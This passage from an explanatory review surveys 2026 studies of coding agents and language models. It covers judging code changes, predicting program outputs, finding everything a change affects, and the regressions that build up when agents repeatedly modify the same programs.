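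With an AUC of 81%, the judge scores a wrong change above a correct one in about one comparison in five. This figure isn't directly comparable to Opus 4.5's 93%, because the two measure different things and Opus 4.5 could read the tests. The judge was still good enough for training. Coding models that learned from its verdicts solved 62.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4% for those that learned from real test results. Training can tolerate many individual mistakes as long as the scores are right on average, but a decision to merge a particular change depends on the score for that change being right.

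Agents that write changes seem to lose little when they cannot run code. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents the same 200 tasks under different rules. At one extreme, the agents could run anything. At the other, their instructions forbade running the project's tests, and the researchers left out the software the project needs to run. Between these two conditions, the share of tasks solved by the two commercial agents, which used Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, differed by a statistically insignificant 1.25 percentage points on average.

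This does not mean that reading code is as good as running the right tests. The agents chose their own tests, and 81% to 100% of the commercial agents' failed fixes had passed them. The agents would have learned more from the official tests, which they could not see. Zeng and colleagues also found larger losses, of 3.0 to 13.9 points, when leading models had to work without a project's usual software. To rule out that the agents had memorised the fixes, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an older open model. It solved about 10% of the tasks under either rule, but a score that low had little room to fall.

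A change can also do what its author intended and still solve the wrong problem. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a check for this, called RETRACE, in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*. RETRACE gives a model the change and the record of how the agent made it, but not the original request, and has the model infer what problem the change seems to address. The model then compares this description with the real request. It also reconstructs the agent's reasons for the change and checks that the change is consistent with them. If either check finds a mismatch, the agent gets specific advice and tries again.

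RETRACE raised the number of solved tasks from 281 to 316 out of 500 with the model GPT-5 mini, and from 379 to 397 with MiniMax M2.5. Just asking the model to review its change against the request lowered the totals slightly, to 274 and 370. Li and colleagues argue that a model reviewing its own work keeps the interpretation that caused its error. Their evidence is mixed. They ran each configuration only once, so the small declines may be chance. In a second agent program, OpenHands, ordinary self-review raised GPT-5 mini's success rate from 37.5% to 53.3% on 120 tasks, which was most of the gain achieved with RETRACE, which reached 56.7%.

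### Predicting what a program will output

Before a model can judge a change, it has to work out what code does with a given input. Researchers test this by giving a model a short program and an input and asking for the exact output. *CWM* (2025) describes a model trained on execution traces, step-by-step records of running programs. It predicted 87.7% of the outputs correctly on CruxEval, a standard set of short Python functions.

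Results on short functions are a poor guide to harder code. Gao, Peng and Ren (2025), in *ReMind*, had five models write programs for the same problems, kept the problems that all five had solved, and asked each model to predict the programs' outputs. OpenAI's o1, set to reason at length, correctly predicted the outputs of 97.4% of its own programs for simple exercises but only 64.0% of its own programs for competition problems. Part of the drop reflects extra chances to fail, because a program counted only if the model predicted the output for every test input, and the competition problems had about 15 inputs each, compared with 7 for the exercises. But o1 had written these programs itself, and they worked, so a model that can write correct code may still fail to predict what it does.

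The models were also less accurate on one another's programs than on their own. On the simple exercises, o1's accuracy fell from 97.4% on its own code to between 77.6% and 88.2% on programs by the other models or by o1 itself on a lower setting, even though all the programs passed the same tests. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 85.5% to about 50%. Accuracy usually recovered a little when a model first rewrote the other program in its own way, which suggests that style was part of the problem. This could be a disadvantage for a team that uses one model to review another's changes, although o1 and DeepSeek-V3 are old models and the effect may have shrunk.

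Another test of this ability is to work backwards from a program's execution to its input. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, gave models complete routes through programs, averaging 233 executed lines and 103 decisions, and asked for an input that would make the program follow each route exactly. The best models succeeded for more than 65% of the routes. When models were asked instead whether a route was possible or would trigger a bug, long reasoning sometimes led them to a wrong answer.

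An agent with tools seems less sensitive to how code looks. Drăgoi took 25 tasks from two Java projects and rewrote the projects without changing what they do, first by renaming about 900 items per task, then by also restructuring conditions and loops and shuffling the order of functions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents attempted each version ten times. Neither agent's success rate changed significantly, and the largest shift was a 2.6-point rise for Anthropic's agent. Both agents tended to read more of the rewritten code.

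The agents in Drăgoi's experiment could compile the code and run tests, so the result does not show that they read unfamiliar code well. They may have misread it just as often and then corrected themselves. The experiment was also too noisy to rule out a small effect. Results for OpenAI's agent varied by more than 10 points between runs of the same task, and a stricter analysis confirmed for only 13 of 24 tasks that they stayed within 2.5 points of the original.

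### Right verdicts without valid reasons

Ugare and Chandra scored only the agent's final yes or no, and they acknowledge that an agent can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Checking the reasoning is much harder, but the halting problem, the question of whether a program always finishes, provides a way to do it. Turing proved that no procedure can answer this question for every program. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested models on it in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*.

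The researchers used 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition between verification tools and asked the models whether each program always finishes. The competition's scoring penalises overconfidence. A correct "always finishes" earns 2 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong "always finishes" loses 32. The researchers collected 20 answers for each program, picked ten at random, and counted the result as unknown unless all the definite answers among those ten agreed. They repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the scores. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have placed them second and third among the specialised tools, although the models used different and generally more expensive computing resources.

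When a model said that a program could run forever, it had to prove this by describing a cycle that the program could repeat endlessly, and a separate tool checked the proof. The proof was valid for only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct verdicts of this kind and 40.7% of Sonnet 4.5's. Formatting errors explain few of the failures, since GPT-5 produced no badly formatted files and only about 5% of Sonnet 4.5's were badly formatted. A model that gave an invalid proof may have understood the program, rather than guessed, and made a mistake in the demanding notation. Still, anyone who accepted only verdicts with valid proofs would have rejected more than half of the correct ones.

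More thorough reasoning can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In one of the 15 questions about code behaviour that Ugare and Chandra used, the agent had to say whether a program needed its check for a missing folder. With the template, Opus 4.5 traced five functions, found a real case in which the folder could be missing and concluded that the check was necessary. It had missed later code that already handled this case, and a reader of its careful traces would have had little reason to suspect the omission.

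*RACE-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' stated reasoning on 528 requests for new features with reference reasoning based on changes that developers had accepted. When a change failed the tests, the agent's reasoning contained 35.7% less of the reference material than when a change succeeded, and 94.1% more steps that the reference did not support. An agent's reasoning therefore gives some indication of whether its change will work. But the reference describes only one acceptable way to build each feature, and a language model wrote parts of it, so some of the unsupported steps may have been sensible.

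Another approach is to have ordinary software check a model's argument. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn an agent's explanation into a list of formal facts and rules. A logic program then tested whether the facts met the conditions for the conclusion. In one example, an agent had declared two pieces of code equivalent. One checked whether an object "has a value" and the other whether it "is empty", and the agent assumed that these must be opposites, although neither piece of code guaranteed that.

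On 20 questions about equivalence, the check caught 6 of the 8 wrong verdicts. On 20 reports of variables used before they were given a value, it confirmed the agent's reasoning in 13. Both samples are small, and the Gemini models used are old. The method also has a limitation that larger samples would not fix. It tests whether the conclusion follows from the agent's claims, but Sistla and colleagues left checking those claims against the code for future work. An agent could therefore wrongly claim that `format` was Python's own function and still pass the check if the rest of its argument was valid.

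### People and models on the same code

Few experiments give people and models the same task. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, reused an experiment in which 50 computer science students had predicted the outputs of 20 functions, each under 15 lines long. Some versions of the functions had meaningless names, misleading names, a scrambled structure, or both meaningless names and a scrambled structure.

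| | Original code | Misleading names | Meaningless names and scrambled structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5% | 38.0% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 51.8% | 56.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 34.2% | 33.0% |

These two models were the best of seven, and the other five got less than 16% of the original functions right. All seven are small enough to run on a single computer. The comparison also puts them at a disadvantage because it averages their scores over 21 prompts, some designed to hamper them, for example by cutting off their reasoning. Gao and colleagues tested o1 on programs for the same family of exercises, and it predicted every output correctly for at least 77.6% of the programs. Leading models are therefore very probably better than students at tracing short functions without running them.

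Misleading names hurt both models more than they hurt the students as a whole. The most experienced students even improved, from 40.5% to 55.6%, which Le and colleagues take as a sign that experts rely less on names. That conclusion is shaky because the "experts" were undergraduates who reported more programming experience than the others, and, judging by the percentages, they probably gave only a few dozen answers in each condition.

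Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, had models answer multiple-choice questions about Java code that 63 students and professional developers had answered in an earlier experiment. The models, particularly the larger ones, tended to understand the same pieces of code as the professionals, but matched the students less well. Telling a model to answer like a student did not reliably improve the match. The study measures whether people and models find the same code difficult, not which of them understands more. The results suggest that code that confuses a professional may also confuse a model. If so, a model's review would add less to a person's review than the model's average score implies.

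Neither experiment had professional engineers and a leading model judge the same change to a working project. Opus 4.5's 93% is not directly comparable to the 28% to 33% of planted bugs that reviewers found in a separate experiment by Spadini and colleagues, because the tasks were so different. The reviewers had a few minutes to find an unknown number of bugs in unfamiliar code, with no correct version to compare it with. Opus 4.5 had to choose between two answers and could read the accepted fix and its tests.

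## How well models find everything a change affects

Language models seem less reliable at finding everything a change affects than at tracing the edited lines. Models with little access to the program found on average fewer than 40% of the affected items. Agents that can explore the whole program do much better. But in one 2026 experiment, the best of ten combinations of agent and model completed only 49% of 203 library upgrades, and agents often failed because they updated only some of the affected files.

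### Finding code before judging it

A model can trace the online shop's edited sort function with little more than the function itself, but it has to find the refund code before it can discover the refund problem. A text search would find that code, because it calls the function by name, but some dependencies can't be found by searching for a name. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a single time limit in a configuration file that may affect both a pool of database connections and a load balancer in different parts of the program. Two features can also depend on each other through data, when one reads what the other has written, or through a convention, such as a rule that the program loads every file in a certain folder.

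A search for callers also returns code that the change doesn't affect. The shop's tax report might call the same function and then add up all the orders, so their sequence wouldn't matter. Researchers therefore score an answer on both precision and recall. Suppose a change affects five parts of a program, and a model names two of them along with two unaffected parts. Its precision is 50% (two of the four parts it named), its recall is 40% (two of the five affected parts), and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 44%.

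### Low scores for models with little access

*A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 40 past changes to Java projects. For each change, GPT-5 received a link to the earlier version of the program on GitHub and the names of the items, such as functions, that developers had edited to carry out the request. It had to name everything else that needed to change as a result. Its median F1 score was 0, so for more than half of the changes it didn't name a single item correctly. It scored 22% or more on only about a quarter of them.

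The researchers told GPT-5 which items had changed but not how, and a reviewer who knew only that the sort function had changed couldn't have predicted much either. When the researchers added the edited lines, the median score stayed at 0, but the top quarter of scores rose to 40% or higher. GPT-5 also had to look up the code through web search, which works less well than searching the files directly.

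In a 2026 study, Stengg and colleagues built a larger answer key from 263 changes to 22 Java projects. Three of the researchers, all experienced in Java, decided whether each of 1,931 edited items carried out the request, had to change as a consequence, or was unrelated. They practised on 20 changes, then all three labelled the same 100 and settled disagreements by majority vote and discussion. Each then labelled another 100 alone. They left out changes with no consequences elsewhere, so they never tested the models on such changes.

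On the 100 shared changes, pairs of labellers agreed on average on only 51% of the items that either person had labelled as consequences. If one labeller's list had been scored against another's, its F1 would have been at most about 68%. The labellers also had an easier task than the models, because they could see which items the developers had edited and only had to sort them.

The researchers first used static analysis, in which ordinary software examines code without running it, to list everything that directly used the edited items or was used by them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, then removed items that didn't need to change and added missing ones, either with one prompt or in three steps.

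| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis alone | 15.8% | 23.5% | 14.6% |
| With Gemini 2.5 Flash, one prompt | 31.9% | 23.1% | 22.4% |
| With Gemini 2.5 Flash, three steps | 32.9% | 33.8% | 29.1% |

Each figure is an average over the changes, so the F1 scores can't be calculated from the other two columns. Answers had to match each item's full name exactly. When the researchers compared only the class and the item's short name, the best F1 rose to 33.3%, so strict matching explains only about four points of the shortfall.

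Gemini's lack of access to the code probably matters more. It received the bug report, the edits and a list of names, but couldn't open the code behind those names. In the shop, it would have had to decide whether the refund code needed to change without reading it. The three steps together typically took 11 seconds and cost less than one US cent. The recall of about 34% is close to the Ericsson developers' 32%, but the developers' precision was 100% and their task was different.

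### Agents with the whole program

In *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*, Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026) measured how much access to a project helps a model find the files a change affects. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 105 written requests from three Python projects and asked which files would have to change. The model's F1 was 20% when it couldn't see the project and 68% to 70% when it could explore it over many steps. OpenAI's Codex agent, using a larger model, scored 75%.

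These scores aren't comparable with Stengg's, because naming a file is easier than naming a function inside it, and the correct answers included files that the request was about. But the same small model did the same task with and without access, so a lack of access can clearly explain a very low score. Even with access, models largely missed explanatory documentation and files that didn't exist yet.

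In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) gave stronger models a task in which missing one effect could mean failure. Most programs rely on libraries, packages of code that other people maintain, and a new version of a library can break the code that uses it. After upgrading a library called glob, one project's developers had to replace `glob.sync` with `globSync` in both the program and a test. Luo and colleagues collected 203 real upgrades that required such repairs. They checked that hidden tests failed after the upgrade alone and passed once the developers' repair was applied. The agents could read and run the whole project, consult the library's documentation and work for up to an hour.

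OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 100 of the 203 upgrades in its best configuration, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 88. Agents were graded by hidden tests, so they didn't have to name anything exactly or make the same edits as the developers. This avoids two weaknesses of the Stengg studies, and the agents were neither weak nor poorly equipped. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

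However, agents that completed 49% of the upgrades may have found much more than 49% of the affected code, because a single mistake can make an upgrade fail. For example, an agent with an 87% chance of handling each affected place correctly, and whose mistakes are independent, will complete only about half of the upgrades that affect five places. Some failures also came from misdiagnosing the problem. When the researchers added instructions to read the migration guide, update affected code throughout the project and test the result, the two best configurations completed about 15% and 6% more upgrades. So the agents could find some of what they had missed when told to be thorough.

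### Effects that developers did not edit

Answer keys based on past edits leave out effects that the developers missed, so a model's precision score drops when it correctly names them. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoided this by running the software. They generated systems of four to seven connected services, changed one part in a way that still passed that part's own tests, and checked which other parts broke.

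One method followed a map of known dependencies and predicted that everything connected to the change would break. Its F1 was 43%, compared with 57% for a small language model trained on the results of earlier changes. The model did better than the map on links the map lacked, but worse on those it contained. Missing links accounted for about 35% of the broken parts, but the researchers had built these gaps into their simulation, so the figure is not an estimate for real software. They also tested an agent on real libraries, and training raised its recall from 28% to 50%. The underlying model had only 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), probably far fewer than leading models have.

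Su and colleagues also prove that a map of dependencies alone can't be enough to predict what an edit will break. For example, many shops could have identical maps, in which the refund code calls the sort function. If an edit changes how that function sorts orders, the refund code breaks in shops where it takes the first order on the list, but keeps working in shops where it looks up the order by number. A predictor given only the map and the edit must give the same answer for every shop. If the refund code breaks in 40% of them, the best prediction is a 40% chance of breaking, and the average squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A more intelligent predictor can't reduce this error without more information, which an agent can get by reading the refund code or running it.

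### Whether agents build and keep a correct picture

An agent that knows how a program fits together has a better idea of where to look for what a change affects. In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) tested how well agents learn this. He generated three Python programs of 27 to 30 files, gave most of the main files uninformative names, and allowed each agent 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching. After every three actions, the agent had to describe all the links it knew of. For comparison, a simple program with no language model read the configuration files and then followed imports, the lines that one file uses to load another.

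| Type of link | Links | GPT-5.3-Codex found | Claude Sonnet 4.6 found | Simple program found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | 150 | 69% | 56% | 58% |
| Function calls between files | 39 | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| One file's output feeds another | 16 | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Links set in a configuration file | 19 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Overall F1 was 68% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 66% for Sonnet 4.6 and 58% for the simple program. Four Google models scored between 15% and 47%. The agents opened only about half of the files, so they couldn't have confirmed every link. The scoring was also strict, with no credit for a link if the agent named a function inside the right file instead of the file itself, or described a call as an import. The low figures for function calls may partly reflect confusion about these categories.

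Instructions had an even larger effect on another task, in which agents had to discover design rules, such as a ban on one file importing another. Every model scored zero until Sapunov explained the answer format more fully, and then Sonnet 4.6 scored 78%. In Gonzo ML's *Do Code Agents Actually Understand the Code They're Working With?*, he describes the original result as a failure of the prompt. He adds that real programs are 10 to 100 times larger than the ones he tested.

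Some agents also lost correct findings as they worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped 12 correct links between one description and the next, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped none. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 68% when its earlier descriptions stayed in view, 54% when it gave only a final description, and 46% when it received all the files at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, did better when it received all the files at once. Sapunov ran each model only once per program, so these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that how an agent works can matter as much as which model it uses. An agent that loses links could also miss more effects over a long series of changes.

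### Noticing what is missing

When an agent overlooks an effect, its diff lacks a necessary edit and contains nothing to mark the gap. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice gaps in a much simpler setting. The researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines from a document, showed models both versions and asked which lines were missing. On text from GitHub pull requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest F1, at 40%. When the researchers inserted lines instead of deleting them, all three models tested this way scored at least 86%.

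The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset and would stand out in any code. Fu and colleagues suggest that models struggle with gaps because attention, the mechanism by which a model relates pieces of text to one another, has nothing to act on where a line was deleted. Scores rose by an average of 35.7% when a placeholder marked each gap, which supports this explanation.

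These models date from early 2025, and an agent with a command line can find every deleted line with an ordinary comparison tool. That tool can't find a missing edit to the refund code, because there is no complete version of the change to compare with. AbsenceBench didn't test this harder case, so it suggests why models may overlook effects but gives little evidence of how often they do.

### How much a supplied map helps

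Ordinary software can work out many of a project's dependencies in advance and give them to an agent as a map, which helps a great deal when the map contains the answer. Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai (2026), in *Repository Intelligence Graph*, gave three commercial agents a map of how the parts of a project depend on and test one another, then asked 30 questions about each of eight projects. On average, the map raised the agents' accuracy by 12.2% and cut the time they needed by 54%. Accuracy improved more in projects with several programming languages (17.7%) than in those with one (6.6%). But the agents could look up some answers directly in the map, and seven of the eight projects were synthetic.

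The benefit was smaller when agents had to find the code to change for real requests. Lin and colleagues added comments to each program that listed direct links, such as which functions call which. An agent using GPT-5.1-codex had five guesses to find every function that needed to change. It succeeded in 85.4% of 274 tasks with the comments and 83.2% without them. The comments also made its results vary less from run to run. Adding data and configuration links let the agent succeed on only 3 tasks it had otherwise failed, and made it take more steps.

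Most of these tasks are a weak test of whether the agent finds everything a change affects, because 84% of them had only one function to find. In a second set, where 36% of the tasks had two or more, the agent succeeded in only 62% without the comments and 63% with them. Fattha and colleagues even found that a summary of each part of the program lowered F1 by three points, perhaps because their agent could already navigate the program by searching.

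A map can also show which tests a change might affect. *TDAD* (2026) found in experiments with two models that such a map reduced regressions, counted as tests that stopped passing, by 70%. An agent can run those tests, so the improvement may come as much from better testing as from better judgement.

Models can break code that depends on a file even when they know about those dependencies. In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) asked five models to tidy 150 Java files without changing what the code did, and gave them information about each file's dependencies. The researchers' software detected at least one broken caller in 106 (7.3%) of the 1,455 complete results. Its high-risk rating, which it gave to 93.8% of the results, is a poor guide to how many were faulty. Only 65 had conclusive test results, and 60 of those passed.

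### Knowledge that the code does not record

An engineer's blog post, *AI Can Find the Code. It Didn't Know How the System Worked*, argues that finding the relevant code isn't the main problem. The author tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 21 past bug fixes in Jenkins, a program of about 2 million lines. The model fixed 12 bugs from the issue description alone and 13 when given a full description and the names of the files to change. Claude Opus 4.7 also fixed 13 from the issue description alone, and both models failed on the same eight bugs.

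In one of these failures, the task was to stop Jenkins users from deleting a build that was still running. Sonnet 4.6 added a check to one command that deletes builds. The correct fix was in the underlying delete function, where it would protect running builds however someone tried to delete them. The author concludes that such failures come from missing knowledge of the system and that better models are unlikely to remove them. But the delete function was in the code, and a model might have found it by searching for other ways to delete a build. Two models and 21 bugs are also too few to support a prediction about future models.

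Some knowledge is absent from the code, as in the Cloudflare incident. At the shop, an employee might copy the first order on the customer page into a letter by hand, and no search of the program would reveal this. An engineer or an agent would have to ask the staff or find a written record of the practice. The Jenkins author recommends keeping records of design decisions and guides for newcomers. The experiments above don't measure how many effects depend on such knowledge, because their answer keys include only effects that appeared in edited files or when the software ran.

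## What happens when agents change the same code many times

Mistakes accumulate when agents keep changing the same program, because they sometimes break things that worked before and rarely repair them later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of tasks agents solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own earlier changes than when they started from the developers'. The loss disappeared when the agents' earlier changes had passed all their tests. However, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a loss of about five points even on agent-written code that had passed its tests, so it is unclear how much of the problem tests could prevent.

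### How small error rates add up

Suppose each change has a 99% chance of breaking nothing that worked before. The chance that two changes in a row break nothing is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and the chance that 100 changes break nothing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If each change has a 99.9% chance of breaking nothing, the chance for 100 changes is 90%. The chance that nothing has broken falls to one half after 69 changes at 99%, and after 693 changes at 99.9%.

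This calculation assumes that every change is equally risky, that mistakes are independent and that nobody fixes them, none of which is quite true. If some programs are much riskier to change than others, more programs will stay free of mistakes than the average error rate suggests, but the rest will have more mistakes. One mistake can also make the next more likely, for example when an agent copies faulty code.

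Repair makes the biggest difference. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of breaking a working program and a 50% chance of fully repairing a broken one. In the long run, breakages and repairs balance, so the program works fully about 98% of the time (0.5 ÷ 0.51), however many changes the agents make. If the chance of repair is only 2%, this drops to about 67% (0.02 ÷ 0.03). Agents have completed some very large rewrites, which would have been close to impossible if every mistake had stayed in the code. In practice, how reliable the code stays depends on how often agents break things and how often someone notices and repairs the damage.

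### The same task from two starting points

When agents succeed less often over a series of changes, their earlier changes may have caused the later failures, or the later tasks may be harder. Pan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third changes in each sequence twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code it had produced in the earlier steps. The request, model and tests were the same both times. Each attempt ran in a new session, so the agent had no record of its earlier work except the code, and it never saw the tests that graded it.

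The researchers first replayed the developers' own changes in order and confirmed that the tests from earlier steps kept passing. They dropped the few tests that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test failed during the experiment, the agent's changes must have caused it. Five coding systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, each ran with two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

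Agents solved fewer new tasks when they started from their own code, in all ten combinations of system and model. The average loss was 5.6 points (margin of error 4.1 to 7.2). Random variation between runs doesn't explain this, because on the first change, when both runs started from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction. The loss also grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third.

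A maintainer also wants earlier features to keep working. When Pan and colleagues counted a task as solved only if all earlier tests passed too, the agent solved 33.6% of tasks when it started from the developers' code and 19.6% when it started from its own, a drop of 14 points. They then split the pairs by whether the agent's own starting code had an inherited test failure, meaning one left by an earlier change.

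| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Solved with all earlier tests passing, from developers' code | The same, from agent's own code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
| Passes, and does not already solve the new task | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | −1.1 points |

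When agents started from code with an inherited failure, only 1.9% of their attempts ended with every test passing. This suggests that agents seldom find and fix such faults on their own initiative. It doesn't measure how well they can repair faults, since nobody asked them to repair anything and they could not see which tests were failing.

Inherited failures also made the new task harder. In a project that reads diffs, an agent had to add a function that accepts a diff as text. The developers' version wraps the text so the program can read it like a file. The agent instead split the text into lines, which removed the line-break characters, and its change failed the tests. The next task was to accept text in a second place. The agent used the wrapper and passed when it started from the developers' code, but it reused the line-splitting and failed again when it started from its own.

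Many inherited failures came from work the agent had not finished, rather than from working code it had broken. Agents solved only about 43% of the first tasks in the runs that carried their changes forward, so more than half of the second tasks had to start from failing code. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change in the previous step. A team that ran the right tests before merging would have rejected these changes. The 14-point loss therefore applies when nothing prevents agents from building on failed changes.

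Agents also broke working features. Starting from the developers' code, which passed all earlier tests, the agents solved about 46% of the new tasks, but only 33.6% with the earlier tests still passing. So about a quarter of the successful changes broke something that an earlier test checked. At that rate, the chance that five successful changes in a row would all be harmless is about 22%. Agents that could run those tests would probably do better, and stronger models might too.

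The last row of the table is the basis for the paper's conclusion that agent-written code is as good a starting point as the developers' own once it passes all earlier tests. In that row, agents did 2.7 points better, with a margin of error from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 better. On the new task alone, however, the margin runs from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 better, so a modest loss is possible. The programs and changes were also small. The median project had 1,744 lines of Python, and the median developer change altered 17 lines in one file.

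### Agent-written code that passes its tests

Patel and colleagues tested agent-written code more directly, using a method called CodeThread. They started with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks of real code changes. For each task, they removed the bodies of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them from a description. The new version had to pass all the existing tests without already solving the original task. The same model then attempted that task twice, once on the developers' version of the functions and once on the agent's.

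The often-quoted drop of "up to 13.1%" is the largest in 16 comparisons. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger changes than SWE-bench Verified, the model GLM 4.7 solved 45.2% of tasks on human code and 32.0% on agent code, a drop of about 13 percentage points. In four of the 16 comparisons, agents did as well or better on agent code. The paper's full counts add up to success rates of about 53% on human code and 48% on agent code, a difference too large to be due to chance. The two attempts had different outcomes in 454 cases, and in 64% of those the attempt on human code succeeded.

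The best clue to the cause was that the agent's version sometimes handled unexpected input differently from the original. In the online shop, an agent might rewrite the order function so that it returns an empty list for an unknown customer, whereas the original stopped with an error. Both versions pass if no test covers an unknown customer, but a later change may rely on the error. When the agent's version differed in this way, the odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high. A language model that examined 262 failures on agent code traced 20.6% of them to differences between the two versions. Most of the other failures seemed unrelated to these differences, and their cause remains unknown.

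The two experiments seem to contradict each other. Patel and colleagues excluded agent code that failed the existing tests, so failing tests can't explain the loss they measured. The results of Pan and colleagues for code that passes its tests also rule out a five-point loss on the measure that requires earlier behaviour to be preserved. So at least one difference between the experiments must affect the results.

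The size of the changes may explain the difference, because larger rewrites give an agent more chances to alter behaviour that no test checks. The combined loss was about three points in SWE-bench Verified, where the agent had rewritten an average of 1.6 functions per task, and about six points in SWE-bench Pro, where it had rewritten 5.5. The typical change in SWE-Maintain was small, and a three-point loss on the new task falls within its margin of error.

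The location of the agent's code may also matter. Patel and colleagues replaced the functions that the next task concerned, while in SWE-Maintain 55 of the 200 later tasks were independent of the earlier changes. If agent-written code causes trouble only when someone has to alter it, including those 55 tasks would make the measured effect smaller. But agents in SWE-Maintain were more likely to do better on their own code when their earlier changes had touched functions that the next task needed, which points against this explanation.

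Patel and colleagues also used older models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5) than the two in SWE-Maintain. In both experiments, the human code may have had an advantage because it is public and the models may have seen it in training. The most likely explanation for the different results is that passing tests removes most of the problems with small agent-written changes, while larger ones can still cause trouble in places the tests don't cover. Nobody has yet confirmed this by running the same models through both experiments.

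### Regressions over longer runs

Programs usually change many more than three times. In *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents worked for up to 20 rounds on each of 100 tasks. Each task covers part of a real Python project's history, with an average of 71 recorded changes over 233 days. In each round, one agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent edits the code to meet them. Separate software then runs the tests, because neither agent is allowed to.

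Most of the 20 models completed fewer than 25% of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, did so on more than 50%. If every task took all 20 rounds, a model with a 50% score would have a 96.6% chance of getting through each round without breaking a passing test, and a model with a 25% score would have a 93.3% chance. Many tasks ended sooner, so the true chance per round was lower.

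These rates include regressions that agents repaired in a later round, so they don't show how many faults remained at the end. Agents were also banned from running tests, which is how they usually catch their own mistakes. Chen and colleagues conclude that regressions become more frequent as the work goes on, but this was true of only 12 of the 20 models, which is close to what chance would produce. Newer models always scored higher overall than older ones from the same company, which is a clearer trend. The experiment dates from March 2026, so current models would probably do better.

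In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger decline. They grouped changes from the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each with a single purpose. The developers had changed an average of 27 files per milestone. Agents attempted the milestones both in sequence, building on their own code, and separately, starting each one from the developers' code. Scores were over 80% when the milestones were attempted separately, but the best score in sequence was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

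Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, describe this as a fall in pass rates, but the 38% is neither a share of tests nor a share of milestones. It combines recall, the share of a milestone's new tests that the agent made pass, with precision, which Deng and colleagues define as:

(tests fixed + 1) ÷ (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

The score for each milestone is the F1 score of recall and precision. The average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 older ones that should keep passing. An agent that passed all 17 new tests but broke 62 older ones, about 1% of them, would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 22.5% (18 ÷ 80), and a score of only 37%. A program could therefore score 38% while still passing about 99% of the older tests. An early fault that nobody repairs can also lower the score at every later milestone.

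A stricter measure that avoids this problem counts only the milestones where every test passes. When working in sequence, no agent completed more than 13.4% of milestones this way, and most of those came early. Agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, but precision stopped improving. In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on the machine-learning library scikit-learn when it did the milestones separately and 21.1% when it did them in sequence.

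Deng and colleagues tracked individual tests through the runs of Opus 4.6 to see when each one began to fail and whether it recovered. Late in a run, new mistakes accounted for a shrinking share of the failures. Most failures carried over from earlier milestones or occurred because the code no longer allowed some tests to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a reviewer, attributed about 57% of these failures to faulty logic in the right place, rather than to missing parts or unnecessary edits. As in SWE-Maintain, the best-supported explanation for the decline is therefore that agents leave regressions unrepaired.

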